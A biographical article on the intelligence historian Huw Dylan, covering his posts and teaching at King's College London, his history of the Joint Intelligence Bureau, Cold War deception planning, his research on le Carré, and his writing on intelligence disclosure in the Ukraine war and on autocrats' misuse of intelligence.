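# Huw Dylan: career and work of a historian of British intelligence

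## Education, posts and teaching

Huw Dylan, a historian of intelligence, is Reader in Intelligence and International Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. He became known for *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War* (2014), the first history of the Joint Intelligence Bureau (JIB). The JIB was a little-known British body that gathered and processed topographic, economic, scientific and atomic intelligence for all the armed services from 1946 to 1964. His later work covers the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Russian intelligence, the war in Ukraine and, more recently, artificial intelligence. According to his King's staff profile, *Dr Huw Dylan*, his research centres on deception operations, intelligence in diplomacy and covert action.

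### The study of intelligence

Intelligence here means information that a state gathers and assesses, often in secret, to help its leaders and armed forces decide what to do. Its historians study who built the agencies, what the agencies found out, and whether anyone in power took notice. British universities took up the subject rather late. In the mid-1980s the Cambridge historian Christopher Andrew and David Dilks edited a book that took its title from the diplomat Sir Alexander Cadogan, who had called intelligence the "missing dimension" of international relations. The British field grew out of that challenge, according to the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence's *The changing face of the academic study of intelligence in the UK* (2025). Moran (2011), in *The Pursuit of Intelligence History*, divides the British writing into periods of absence, emergence and "efflorescence", and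 describes a literature that ranges from lurid media accounts and conspiracy theories to weighty official histories.

Secrecy accounts for much of the delay. The government officially acknowledged the Security Service (MI5) only in 1989, and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ only in 1994. Archives have opened since, but very unevenly. According to the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, SIS releases nothing. MI5 has released records up to the 1960s and GCHQ up to slightly earlier, while Defence Intelligence, the part of the field where Dylan began, has released its papers "incoherently". Historians of American intelligence have a much easier task.

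Anyone writing about SIS in the Cold War therefore has to rely on sources outside the service, sometimes including those of its adversaries. *'An anarchy of treason'* (Dylan and Burton, 2023), an article on the novelist John le Carré, takes its figures for SIS agents lost in East Germany around 1960 from research in the records of the Stasi, the East German security service. These figures are better than nothing, but the Stasi had reasons to overstate how many spies it caught.

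The field has grown despite this. The King's Centre keeps a database of more than 8,000 publications on intelligence from the 1980s onwards. The number published each year roughly doubled between 2016 and 2022, and nearly doubled again by 2024. The United States is still the most studied country, followed by Britain.

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which comes up throughout Dylan's work, is the British government committee that produces assessments from all intelligence sources. The similarly named Joint Intelligence Bureau (JIB) had a narrower job, gathering and analysing particular kinds of material. The JIC's records are open into the early 1980s, which makes it one of the better documented parts of the British intelligence system.

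Open-source intelligence is drawn from publicly or commercially available material, such as commercial satellite photographs or videos on social media. In *How has public intelligence transformed the way this war has been reported?*, Dylan (2022) wrote, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine, that an ordinary citizen with a small budget and a web connection could follow the movement of aircraft and armour during the Russian build-up. Investigative groups such as Bellingcat, he added, did this expertly. Columns of vehicles show what an army can do and often hint at what it intends, but Dylan judged President Putin's next moves to be "orders of magnitude more difficult to estimate" than the size of an armoured column.

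A deception operation is a planned effort to make an adversary believe something false and act on it. During the Second World War the British, with help from novelists, fed false plans to the Abwehr, German military intelligence. Morrison (2023) describes a sustained campaign of manipulation that got the Germans to believe such plans and act on them.

Covert action is a state's attempt to influence events abroad while hiding or denying its role, whereas spying is meant to gather information. Its main types, as taught in East Carolina University's *Syllabus SECS 6330 Covert Action and Hybrid Warfare Spring 2025* (2025), are propaganda, political action, coups and paramilitary operations. "Active measures" is the Soviet and Russian name for similar activities, and Dylan uses both terms in his teaching.

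### Education and posts

Dylan received his doctorate from Aberystwyth University on 14 December 2010. Len Scott and Paul Maddrell supervised his thesis, *The Joint Intelligence Bureau*, which covers the Bureau's work from 1946 to 1964. In it, Dylan argued that the Bureau was a compromise between people who wanted to centralise military intelligence and people who wanted each service to keep its own. The Oxford University Press book followed in 2014. More than a decade after the thesis, Dylan drew on Maddrell's work in the Stasi's records for the le Carré article.

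His promotions at King's have to be inferred from dated bylines and notes. British academics of his generation typically rise from lecturer to senior lecturer to reader, the rank just below professor. The entry *Dylan, Huw* in KrimDok, a German criminology library catalogue, lists him as a lecturer, based on a web page as it stood on 4 November 2020. His byline at King's on 1 March 2022 was Senior Lecturer, and the contributor note to the le Carré article, published in July 2023, lists him as a Reader. If those titles were up to date, he rose two ranks in under three years. By June 2026 he was also Deputy Director of Education in the department.

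Maiolo recounts in *War Studies at KCL* how the department moved from military history and strategic studies to a wide range of present-day security problems, which it now studies with the methods of several disciplines. Dylan's research has moved in much the same direction, from a defence bureau of the 1940s to chatbots.

He also belongs to the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, which brings together scholars, practitioners, visiting fellows and doctoral researchers "from four continents", according to the *KCSI Mission Statement*. Its director is Michael Goodman, one of Dylan's co-authors, who wrote the official history of the JIC, according to *Michael S Goodman*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. Dylan's member page at the Centre lists publications up to September 2026 and still gives his rank as Reader.

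Dylan has a connection with Norway too, as an Associated Researcher at the Norwegian Intelligence School's Centre for Intelligence Studies. He was already a visiting Associate Professor at the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School when he was a lecturer, according to an undated author's note at the bookseller LoveReading, *Books By Huw Dylan, David Gioe, Michael S. Goodman*.

### Teaching

According to the same note, he leads the MA in Intelligence and International Security. Most of his teaching centres on this degree, which takes one year full-time or two years part-time. Students need 180 credits to pass: 60 from a dissertation, 45 from a compulsory core module and 75 from options.

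Dylan teaches on the core module, Intelligence in Peace and War, which gives a broad account of how intelligence developed and how agencies practise it. King's College London's *Intelligence & International Security MA* (for 2025 entry) describes the degree's wider aims, which are for students to understand the institutions and processes of modern intelligence, the problems of collecting and assessing information, how far anyone can predict world events, and the ethical and political difficulties of secret work. Teaching includes lectures, games and exercises, and senior practitioners give masterclasses.

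His other master's modules are narrower. The Past and Present of British Intelligence traces where the United Kingdom's intelligence machinery came from and how it has operated, the area of his doctoral research. Espionage: A Global History follows the development of intelligence across many countries, which is useful because so much of the field's literature is about the United States and Britain. Influence: Covert Action, Active Measures, and Deception covers how states use secret power to get what they want.

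King's College London's *Teaching & modules* lists the British intelligence and influence modules at 15 credits each, so a student who took both on top of the core would earn 75 of the 180 credits in modules that Dylan leads or helps to teach. A 15-credit module typically involves two hours of classes a week for ten weeks and 130 hours of private study. Espionage: A Global History is not listed, but King's publishes only a typical selection of options, which change every year. The selection includes Armchair Intelligence, a module on open sources and online investigation, but Dylan's profile does not name it among his own.

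Beyond the degree, he leads and contributes to executive education for people already in work. He has supervised several doctoral students to completion and offers supervision in intelligence history, contemporary intelligence and security, and the Cold War history of Britain and the United States. Another of his areas is "warning, deception, and surprise", which concerns why states fail to see an attack coming, particularly when the attacker is working hard to mislead them.

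### Writers in Intelligence

Some of Dylan's research connects intelligence history with novels. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, funds this work through the project "Writers in Intelligence: The Secret State and the Public Sphere". Jago Morrison, a specialist in contemporary literature at Brunel University, is the principal investigator. Alan Burton, who has written a historical dictionary of British spy fiction, is the research fellow, and Dylan contributes expertise in intelligence history. Articles from the project appeared in 2023, and Dylan's profile still listed it as current work in June 2026.

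Brunel University's *Writers in British Intelligence* sets out a plan to study how five writers have acted as go-betweens for secret agencies and the public. William Le Queux was a popular novelist of the 1900s, when government regarded a state "secret police" as un-British, and the researchers ask how his campaign about spies could help to force the creation of Britain's first state intelligence service. Dennis Wheatley and John Masterman used their skill as novelists in wartime deception, then broke official silence about it some 25 years after the war. John le Carré was a serving SIS officer when he published the novel that made him famous. Stella Rimington became the first publicly acknowledged head of MI5 in 1992 and later wrote memoir and fiction, and the researchers ask whether her openness hid more than it revealed.

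The plan also promised a symposium, a collection of essays, an online exhibition and a blog. The work has led to a special issue of the journal *Intelligence and National Security*. In its introduction, *Between the secret state and the public sphere*, Burton, Dylan and Morrison (2023) find that spies turn to writing for very different reasons, some to justify a dubious role and others to attack a poisonous security culture. Spy fiction has sometimes helped the agencies and sometimes hindered them. They add that exposing a part of intelligence work can feed conspiracy theories instead of clearing things up.

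Dylan's most detailed contribution is the article with Burton on le Carré's early novels, above all *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* (1963). Readers at the time found the book startlingly authentic, and Dylan and Burton ask why. Part of their answer is what they call public history, meaning everything a newspaper reader could already have learned about spying. Canada published a report on Soviet spies in 1946 and Australia another in 1955. The press pursued the story of the vanished diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean for a decade. In 1961 the Portland spy ring, which had stolen naval secrets, stood trial in unusually open hearings, and the SIS officer George Blake got 42 years for working for the Soviets. Le Carré himself said he had prepared by "reading up the literature".

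The other part is more contentious. Le Carré, whose real name was David Cornwell, had served in intelligence in West Germany, but he always denied having insider's knowledge of the East. He liked to say that the book could not be authentic because the authorities had let it appear. Dylan and Burton don't believe him. In the novel the British lose their networks in East Germany and a prized agent who had supplied political and economic secrets. Maddrell's work in the Stasi's files, published about fifty years later, shows very similar losses. Blake's information helped the Stasi to identify roughly 100 spies between 1958 and 1961, and he probably betrayed five who had supplied high-grade political and economic material.

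Simon Willmetts, another scholar of spy fiction, had argued that any attempt to find le Carré's real experience in his invented worlds "quickly runs aground". The parallels that Dylan and Burton assemble are a decent reply, but they show only that the novel matches the files, not how le Carré got the material. The article's first half makes a private source harder to establish, because the more the trials and newspapers had revealed, the less he needed one. The economic intelligence is the best evidence for inside knowledge, since so little about it was public, but a well-read novelist might have guessed that spies in a planned economy would seek information about economic planning. Dylan and Burton write of a "strong possibility" and then, a sentence later, of material that only a professional could have had, but the evidence better fits the first, weaker wording.

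## The Joint Intelligence Bureau and Cold War deception

Dylan first studied the Joint Intelligence Bureau (JIB), which historians had long neglected. The JIB, which did not run spies, collected maps, trade figures and technical reports and tried to work out what they meant for a possible war with the Soviet Union. In *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War*, Dylan (2014) followed the Bureau from its wartime origins to its end. He argued that it did this work well while taking part in a long dispute in Whitehall over who should control military intelligence.

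### A compromise in Whitehall

British officials were discussing the future of intelligence in 1943. The wartime system had served them well, but it was too large and expensive for peace, and the services often duplicated one another's work. It also had serious gaps in topographical intelligence, which covers the ground, ports, railways and airfields that matter in a campaign. The JIC argued that first-class intelligence would let Britain spend less on preparing for war, according to Ryan Shaffer's 2015 review of *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War* in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

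In his thesis, Dylan described a compromise between the centralisers and the separate services. From 1946 the JIB took over economic and topographic work that the Army, Navy and Air Force all needed, while each service kept its own intelligence branch. Dylan thought this an appropriate response to the need to centralise and save money.

The compromise wasn't very stable. The Bureau's remit grew to include more scientific work and, in 1957, atomic intelligence, and each gain meant a loss for somebody else. Aldrich's review article on British and American intelligence, *The 100 Billion Dollar Brain* (2015), describes traditionalists who believed that only Army experts could study artillery and that the Air Force should control the analysis of enemy radar. The JIB's director, Major General Kenneth Strong, fought them for years to have several services study missiles and radar jointly.

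Strong had unusual standing for the head of such an obscure office. He had been General Eisenhower's intelligence chief in the war, and Eisenhower had appealed directly to Churchill to keep him. As president, Eisenhower reportedly toyed with making him Director of the CIA. Strong used his American friendships to expand exchanges of information and staff with Washington. Dylan places him closer to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than any other Briton, with the JIB gathering intelligence in Cuba for the United States. A review of *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War* in Reviews in History singles this out as a fresh view of a familiar event.

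In 1964 Lord Mountbatten, the Chief of the Defence Staff, merged the JIB and the three service branches into the Defence Intelligence Staff, with Strong as its first head. The merger came 18 years after the compromise and largely gave the centralisers what they had wanted. Dylan calls the JIB the "nucleus" of the new body. The merger was partly meant to save money, since Britain could less easily afford duplication than the United States, which had its own Defense Intelligence Agency.

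### Maps, trade and open sources

Topography was the JIB's main work at first, and it became more urgent when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. British planners needed to know how to disable Soviet airfields and railways before the Soviets could attack. Railway maps also gave some idea of how ready a country was for war, because an army that moves by train needs track. By October 1950 the Bureau had a report on Soviet airfields. One of its studies considered which Soviet towns would burn most readily if bombed.

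Much of the Bureau's work was slow and cumulative. It gathered facts for planners to use, and its influence on any one decision is hard to trace, except in economic intelligence. Britain and its allies restricted the sale of strategic goods to communist countries through an arrangement known as CoCom. JIB staff monitored trade and shipping, studied what the Soviet economy lacked, and recommended which exports to control. Their advice could be unwelcome when it concerned goods such as rubber, which was useful to the Soviet Union but also a valuable British export. According to Reviews in History, Dylan best shows that intelligence changed what the government did in his discussion of export policy.

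The Korean War extended the same work to China and North Korea. In 1951 the JIB and the US Navy disagreed about the value of a naval blockade of China, and the CIA apparently sided with the JIB.

The JIB relied heavily on open sources from the late 1940s onwards, half a century before the internet made this fashionable. It also got information informally from businessmen, and Dylan devotes much of a chapter to these links. They were cheap, which mattered because the bureau had little money. It's less clear how much weight the JIB's analysts or the JIC gave the material. As Reviews in History points out, critics have long accused intelligence agencies of preferring secrets to better information that was publicly available.

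### The missile gap

The "missile gap" is the clearest test of Dylan's favourable verdict. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could hit the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviets successfully tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his rockets, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

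British and American analysts worked from very similar, possibly identical, raw intelligence. The JIB received reports from German engineers who had worked on rockets in the Soviet Union. Later, powerful American radars in Turkey and the Aleutian Islands tracked the test flights. The two sides made different assumptions about how soon the Soviets would deploy a missile after a successful test. According to Aldrich, the Americans expected no delay, while the British thought practical problems would cause one. Strong told the British Chiefs of Staff in 1958 that the Americans were simply wrong.

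Strong's staff were also reluctant to treat space flights as proof of military strength. After a Soviet probe hit the moon in September 1959, the JIB noted that hitting the moon was much easier than hitting a target thousands of miles away on Earth. In November, Khrushchev claimed that one factory had produced 250 long-range rockets in a year, and Strong advised the Minister of Defence that Khrushchev was exaggerating.

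Strong was right about the ICBMs. O'Daly (2016), in *Living in the shadow*, a doctoral thesis on British intelligence and Soviet nuclear weapons, reports, drawing on later research in Soviet archives, that only four were ready at their main base at the end of 1960. In February 1961 President Kennedy asked Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientist at the British Ministry of Defence, what he thought of "my missile gap". Zuckerman replied, "What missile gap, Mr President?", and Kennedy laughed.

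The forecasts make the British look less impressive. In 1955 the ministry's chief scientific adviser, relying on JIB assessments, said that Soviet ICBMs would not be operational until 1965, which was about five years too late. In a paper of May 1959 the JIC went the other way and allowed that the Soviets might have "hundreds" by 1962. The paper gave the American view as ten prototypes by the end of 1960, which was fairly close to the four that existed. Other American estimates were much more alarming, which is why there was a controversy. In February 1962 the JIC expected 12 to 20 ICBMs that year and perhaps 85 to 100 in 1963. By then it had satellite photographs and information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States.

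These were the JIC's figures, and the JIB was only one contributor, but they suggest that the British did better because they expected deployment to be slow, not because they could count missiles. Dylan also points to the different assumptions held by British and American analysts, and to a degree of conservatism on both sides. But he found that British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain but not America, were relatively poor for most of the period. According to O'Daly, the JIC thought in 1959 that the Soviets might have 700 to 800 missiles of one medium-range type, while later research found that they deployed 48.

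Politics probably helped the British too. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that when an estimate gives a range, people with a cause can pick the highest number. In Washington, some armed services and manufacturers stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. O'Daly sees little sign that such interests distorted British estimates of ICBMs. Dylan sent him chapters on the JIB while he was writing, so he isn't an entirely independent witness, but he also worked through the JIC's papers himself.

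### The files and the reviewers

Dylan had no JIB archive to consult. The Bureau's papers are scattered through the records of the Ministry of Defence, the Cabinet Office, the Air Ministry and the Foreign Office, so he had to look for traces of it in files created for other purposes. He also used interviews, private papers and foreign archives. The foreign archives were especially useful because the JIB had shared so much of its work abroad. The US Army's records, for example, contain JIB reports on the weaknesses of the Russian transport system (1947) and on the ports and coast of Egypt (1949).

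Aldrich, himself a historian of British intelligence, called the research outstanding, and Reviews in History called the book the definitive work on the JIB. Shaffer thought it well researched but wanted more about operations and less about organisation. He also wanted more on links with Western Europe, alongside the material on America and the Commonwealth.

The reviewer for Reviews in History made more searching criticisms, finding little sense of debate inside the Bureau, which comes across as having a single opinion and as very much Strong's "one man show". Dylan admits that few sources show how JIB analysts reached their conclusions. That's a reasonable defence, but the gap matters for his argument. If the analysts' disagreements are lost, it is hard to know whether Strong was speaking for them in 1958 or overruling them, and so whether the credit belongs to the Bureau or to Strong's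 own judgement.

The reviewer also wanted to know more about how the JIB's work fed into the JIC. Missing records are a weaker excuse here, since many of the JIC's minutes and reports from these years are open and Dylan has used them extensively. But a finished JIC paper gives the agreed view and usually omits the bargaining behind it, so even a thorough search might not have shown who gave way to whom.

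Dylan describes a worldwide network of regional and Commonwealth bureaux with the JIB at its centre, but the reviewer was left unsure what the outlying bureaux did or how much they mattered. Few of their records survive. British officials more than once altered or delayed papers on Chinese missiles while they waited for Australian views, which is some evidence that the Australians had influence but doesn't establish much about the rest of the network.

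Aldrich notes that the link between GCHQ and the JIB's nuclear targeting is likely to stay partly hidden for some time, a gap that no outside historian could have filled. Reviews in History suggested Dylan to write an official history of Defence Intelligence, if one is ever written. *The Authorised History of British Defence Economic Intelligence* (Davies, 2019) has since covered part of that subject, from 1929 to 1990, with special emphasis on the JIB.

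### Deceiving Moscow and Beijing

The London Controlling Section, another small British organisation, tried to mislead the Soviet Union while the JIB was trying to find out what the Soviets had. It had coordinated Britain's strategic deception in the Second World War and carried on into the Cold War. Dylan and Len Scott, his former supervisor, wrote an article about this later work, and Dylan has since written three more on his own.

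In *Super-weapons and Subversion*, Dylan (2015) looks at the years before Britain could threaten to retaliate with atomic bombs. The government asked the Section to help deter the Soviet Union and China from starting a war or threatening British interests by making Britain seem a more dangerous opponent than it was. Some of the ploys were physical and military, and others were political and subversive. Dylan finds that the Section struggled to carry them out. It could not repeat the great strategic deceptions of the Second World War and had to settle for more limited ones.

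Deception was harder in the Cold War than in the Second World War. During the war the British could read many German messages and see whether the enemy had believed a false story. They had nothing comparable for the Soviet leadership. As late as 1958 Strong wrote that there was "scarcely any evidence" of how Soviet leaders thought or would act, and it is difficult to deceive people when you know so little about what they already believe. It was also hard to tell whether deception meant to deter an attack had succeeded. If the Soviet Union didn't attack, the deception might have worked, or the Soviets might never have planned to attack. British files can't show which, and a Soviet file could do so only if it gave a very frank account of the leadership's intentions.

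The second article, "Operation TIGRESS", appeared in the *Journal of Intelligence History* (2015) and concerns Britain's first atomic test, in 1952. The deception served counterintelligence, the work of detecting and frustrating foreign spies, so the likeliest target was Soviet intelligence. In deceptions of this kind, planners typically plant false information and watch where it turns up. The results can be easier to judge than those of an attempt at deterrence, because planners learn something when a planted story comes back through a suspected channel, whether or not it changed policy in Moscow.

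The third article, *SIS, Grigori Tokaev, and the London Controlling Section* (Dylan, 2019), is about Colonel Grigori Tokaev, a Soviet officer and rocket specialist who defected to the British from Berlin in 1948. It shows that he became useful to deception planners as well as to analysts. The target was again the Soviet Union, and Tokaev's knowledge of the country allowed the British to design more intricate political and military deceptions.

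Dylan stresses how far the British tolerated Tokaev's idiosyncrasies, and takes this as a sign of how much trouble they had applying wartime methods to the Cold War. O'Daly helps to explain their patience, since Tokaev was probably the only Soviet human source they had at the time. Much of what he knew about rockets was hearsay from his service in Germany, and he may have exaggerated his own importance, but he had overheard enough about the Soviet missile range at Kapustin Yar for the British to locate it. The article gives good grounds for thinking that he improved British plans, but it is much harder to show whether those plans misled anyone in Moscow.

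*Cover for Thor* (Scott and Dylan, 2010) examines Celestial, an outline plan to deceive the Soviets about the American-supplied Thor missiles based in Britain from 1959 to 1963. The missiles were vulnerable to attack, and the planners wanted to use a mix of accurate and false information to persuade the Soviets that the missiles would be hard to put out of action. Scott and Dylan conclude that the planners seem to have given little thought to how this might backfire. If the Soviets had believed the story, for instance, they might have aimed more warheads at Britain to be sure of destroying the missiles.

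## Joint work on the CIA, Ukraine and leaders who misuse intelligence

Since 2017 Dylan has worked on most of his larger projects with co-authors, and his interest has shifted from what intelligence agencies knew about an enemy to what presidents and prime ministers did with the information.

Michael Goodman, the official historian of the JIC, spent many years on secondment to the Cabinet Office, according to King's College London's *Professor Michael Goodman*. David V. Gioe is a historian and former CIA officer. Thomas Maguire of Leiden University studies how governments mix intelligence with propaganda and leads a Dutch-funded project on why they disclose intelligence, according to King's College London's *Dr Thomas Maguire*. Elena Grossfeld studies Russian intelligence.

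### Two reference books

Dylan edited *The Palgrave Handbook of Security, Risk and Intelligence* (2017) with Goodman and Robert Dover. He later drew on *Spinning Intelligence* (2009), a book Dover and Goodman had edited on how spies and journalists use each other, when he wrote about Ukraine.

*The CIA and the Pursuit of Security* (2020), by Dylan, Gioe and Goodman, combines declassified documents with historical commentary. Goodman had helped produce a volume of JIC documents for the same publisher, Edinburgh University Press, in 2014. One chapter of the CIA book covers the American side of the dispute over the supposed bomber and missile gaps, which Dylan had already studied from the British side. The format is useful for studying intelligence estimates because readers can look for the caveats that politicians left out. Its weakness is that the three historians could choose only from papers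 the CIA had decided to release. The book is still Dylan's latest, according to the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence.

### Why governments give secrets away

From November 2021 the American and British governments repeatedly warned in public that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and even suggested a likely date. In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) ask why governments that normally guard their secrets would do this. They study intelligence disclosure, a government's deliberate release of intelligence to influence people outside it. They think the practice was old, but that the scale and speed of this campaign were new, as was the attempt to expose Russian moves before they happened.

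A government can release raw intelligence, such as a satellite photograph or an intercepted call, or finished intelligence, which is an analyst's report based on such material. Before the invasion, London and Washington released some satellite images and briefed trusted journalists, but they mostly gave the public conclusions with little or no evidence. State Department spokesman Ned Price described an alleged Russian plan for a fake video, and when Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was, Price said he had just delivered it.

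Dylan and Maguire also classify intelligence releases by how honest they are. A government may publish what it believes and originally wrote for its own officials, collect and spin material mainly to persuade outsiders, or make things up. They say London and Washington did both of the first two over Ukraine, while Moscow fabricated material. This is fairly frank about their own side, though an outsider would often struggle to tell an honest assessment from a spun one.

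Governments disclose intelligence for several reasons, including to justify what they have done. In 1927 the Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, had to defend a police raid on the Soviet trade mission in London that had found very little, so he and his ministers quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams. The Soviets changed their codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers could read much less of Moscow's high-grade diplomatic traffic. Their service told new recruits the story as a warning about politicians.

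Governments also use intelligence to get allies to act. In 1917 Britain privately showed the Americans a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered to support Mexican claims on US territory if Mexico joined the war. This doesn't always work. George W. Bush's administration lobbied Canada and France with its intelligence on Iraq in 2003, but neither joined the invasion.

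Governments sometimes release intelligence to help people protect themselves, as with official terrorist threat levels or warnings to companies about hackers. Dylan and Maguire think governments more often want to embarrass an adversary that is lying. Adlai Stevenson did this at the United Nations in 1962 with photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 1983, after Moscow denied involvement in shooting down a Korean airliner, the United States released recordings of the Soviet pilots responsible.

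A newer reason for governments to disclose intelligence is pressure from outside government. If open-source investigators such as Bellingcat are going to reveal a troop movement anyway, a government gains less by keeping quiet and may look foolish if it does.

### What Britain and the United States released

When Russian troops without insignia appeared in Crimea in 2014, senior American intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from disclosing what it knew about them, even to NATO. In 2021, officials who remembered this chose to disclose intelligence.

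The disclosures began in private, when the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow in early November and told Putin what Washington knew of his plans. Two weeks later Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence, took assessments to NATO headquarters. Late in the year the JIC in London judged that an invasion was "highly likely". British officials then began vetting secret material from GCHQ, SIS and their American partners for release. One British insider described seeing highly classified material on his desk one day and in public the next.

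Until January the public releases dealt mainly with the Russian build-up and relied on open sources and less sensitive imagery. In January and February they became more detailed and probably drew on more sensitive sources. The two governments now described Russian plans to install a pliant government in Kyiv and to stage attacks and blame them on Ukraine. In early February Britain set up a Government Information Cell to counter Russian claims in five languages, partly through advertising agencies. Dylan and Maguire compare it to the Information Research Department, Britain's anti-communist propaganda body of the early Cold War. An ally of Liz Truss, then Foreign Secretary, made the same comparison approvingly.

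The releases continued after the invasion on 24 February. Britain's Defence Intelligence posted daily updates on social media. Ukraine and Germany disclosed intercepted conversations among Russian troops, partly as evidence of war crimes. American and European officials told journalists that China had some advance knowledge of the plans.

### Did disclosure fail?

On 25 January 2022, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told Parliament that declassifying intelligence would help achieve "credible deterrence". Russia invaded Ukraine a month later. Dylan and Maguire accept that the two governments failed to deter Putin, but add that historians may one day learn from Russian sources whether the disclosures disrupted his plans at all. Dylan had faced a similar problem when he studied the London Controlling Section, because he couldn't measure its effect on Moscow from British files.

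Their main answer is that the governments may also have had a smaller aim, to deny Russia a believable excuse for invading. Four days before the invasion, President Biden said that exposing the plans would help remove any reason Russia might give for it. The shift in January from troop numbers to staged provocations fits this reading, although Dylan and Maguire admit it may only reflect when the Russians planned them.

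The answer is partly convincing. By the time Biden spoke, deterrence was close to failing, and a government in that position has good reason to describe its purpose more modestly. But warning people about a fake atrocity before it happens makes sense only if someone cares who gets the blame, so the smaller aim wasn't just a later excuse. It is less clear how much credit the agencies deserve for achieving it, because independent analysts quickly exposed Russia's shoddy forgeries and, as Dylan and Maguire say themselves, needed little help from state intelligence.

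The effect on allies is just as hard to isolate. In December the German Chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia a private business project. By mid-February he had warned of "serious consequences" and dismissed Russian talk of genocide in the Donbas as ridiculous. Dylan and Maguire think public disclosure helped push him towards this firmer position. Yet he wouldn't publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline, or promise to send lethal weapons, until Russia recognised the breakaway provinces and invaded.

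France was harder to persuade. French agencies thought Russia was bluffing, and the British and Americans could not share the sources that might have changed their minds. General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, later lost his job over the mistake.

Many people outside government weren't convinced either. Analysts and political leaders widely doubted that there would be a full-scale invasion, according to a later analysis in War on the Rocks, although Dylan and Maguire open by writing that few could claim to have been truly surprised. Reuters spoke to more than a dozen sources at the time, some of them Western intelligence officials, and nearly all thought an invasion was unlikely to be imminent. Memories of Iraq probably contributed to this doubt, since the same two governments had been publicly and badly wrong in 2003.

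### The price of openness

The most familiar danger, as Baldwin's telegrams show, is that the target works out how you got the information and cuts off your access. Dylan and Maguire call this an adaptation cost. Disclosure can put people at risk as well as the ability to read codes. Britain lost Aimen Dean as an agent inside al-Qaeda after someone, allegedly in Vice President Dick Cheney's office, briefed a journalist about him. The target may also leave a compromised channel open and use it to pass false information. Burton Gerber, a former CIA station chief in Moscow, worried before the invasion that Putin might be planting some of the threats that Washington was announcing.

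Disclosing intelligence can also make a crisis harder to end. During the Korean War, President Truman knew that Soviet pilots were flying against American forces but kept it secret, so neither government came under public pressure to escalate. Dylan and Maguire ask whether Putin could have backed down without losing face once the world knew his plans. If he couldn't, the warnings may have made an invasion slightly more likely, though nobody outside the Kremlin can know.

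In the spring of 2022 American insiders told reporters, without authorisation, that US intelligence had helped Ukraine to kill Russian generals and sink the cruiser *Moskva*. Biden was reportedly furious about the leaks. Dylan and Maguire fear that a policy of openness blurs the distinction between leaks and authorised releases, because officials who see secrets in the news every day may become more willing to disclose the ones they hold.

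Trust is another problem, because a successful warning can look like a false alarm. In 1961 British intelligence expected Iraq to attack Kuwait, Britain sent troops, and the attack never came. Dylan and Maguire, in *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public*, add that published intelligence often lacks the nuance of the classified version and reaches readers who don't know its limits. They also point to Singapore, which avoids publicly accusing China of covert influence because it fears economic retaliation.

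Dylan and Maguire nonetheless welcome the change, provided that agencies protect their sources and independence and that people look critically at what governments release. Such scrutiny is difficult when governments withhold the evidence. Ukraine was also an unusually easy case, because publicly available satellite images showed the armour, and the presence of field hospitals suggested that Russia was not bluffing. In a crisis over a secret weapons programme, the public would have much less to check.

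### Putin and the autocrat's paradox

Western agencies foresaw the invasion of Ukraine, but Putin misjudged the country. In *The Autocrat's Intelligence Paradox* (2023), Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld blame much of this misjudgment on how he managed his own intelligence services. The paradox is that a ruler can have large, powerful agencies and still learn little from them.

Modern Diplomacy's *The Failures of Russian Intelligence in the Ukraine War* (2023), a second-hand account of what appears to be this article, stresses that authoritarian regimes often cannot accept that dissent is "offered in good faith". If the ruler takes disagreement for disloyalty, an officer who sees a colleague suffer for a gloomy report will write a more cheerful one. The ruler then takes several such reports for independent confirmation of his views and becomes even less willing to listen to the next objection.

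Some evidence from Russia fits this account. Shortly before the invasion, Putin humiliated Sergey Naryshkin, head of the foreign intelligence service (SVR), at a televised meeting of the Security Council. According to King's College London's *What does the war in Ukraine tell us about Russian intelligence*, Russia's agencies are rivals and no body coordinates their views as the JIC does in Britain, so each agency depends heavily on its chief's personal relations with Putin. But the same commentary suggests that the failure may have been the policymaker's rather than the agencies'. It also cautions that little of the reporting has been verified.

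Some of the evidence came from Britain, whose wartime disclosures included the claim that fearful advisers had misled Putin about how hard the Ukrainians would fight. That may well be true, but it is also what a government would release to embarrass him, and Dylan and Maguire themselves advise reading such claims critically.

RUSI's *No War for Old Spies* disputes how much the usual theory of autocracy can explain, and blames outdated Soviet attitudes instead. The range of the failures lends some support to its doubts about the theory. Fear of contradicting Putin might explain why nobody told him that Ukraine would resist, but it doesn't explain well why the army prepared badly for the mud season or why soldiers failed to keep their operations secret. France's agencies, which answered to an elected president, also misread Russia's intentions.

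*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a paper on "degenerate autocracy", presents a formal model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. In the model, better-informed subordinates exist but cannot stop the ruler. Dylan and his colleagues emphasise a different fault, which is that the ruler never gets an honest assessment. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell which fault had occurred in Moscow.

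### Trump and the American agencies

Dylan has since applied some of this thinking to the Trump administration. In *The Loyalty Trap*, a commentary that RUSI published on 12 June 2026, he argues that the administration punishes people for bringing the President unwelcome news, even though that is part of their job. He cites the article on Putin twice, along with reports on the removal in 2025 of one of the CIA's most senior Russia analysts and of the head of the National Security Agency, whose removal a far-right activist had urged. In September, the *RUSI Journal* published his peer-reviewed article with Grossfeld, *Trump and the Undermining of US Intelligence Power*.

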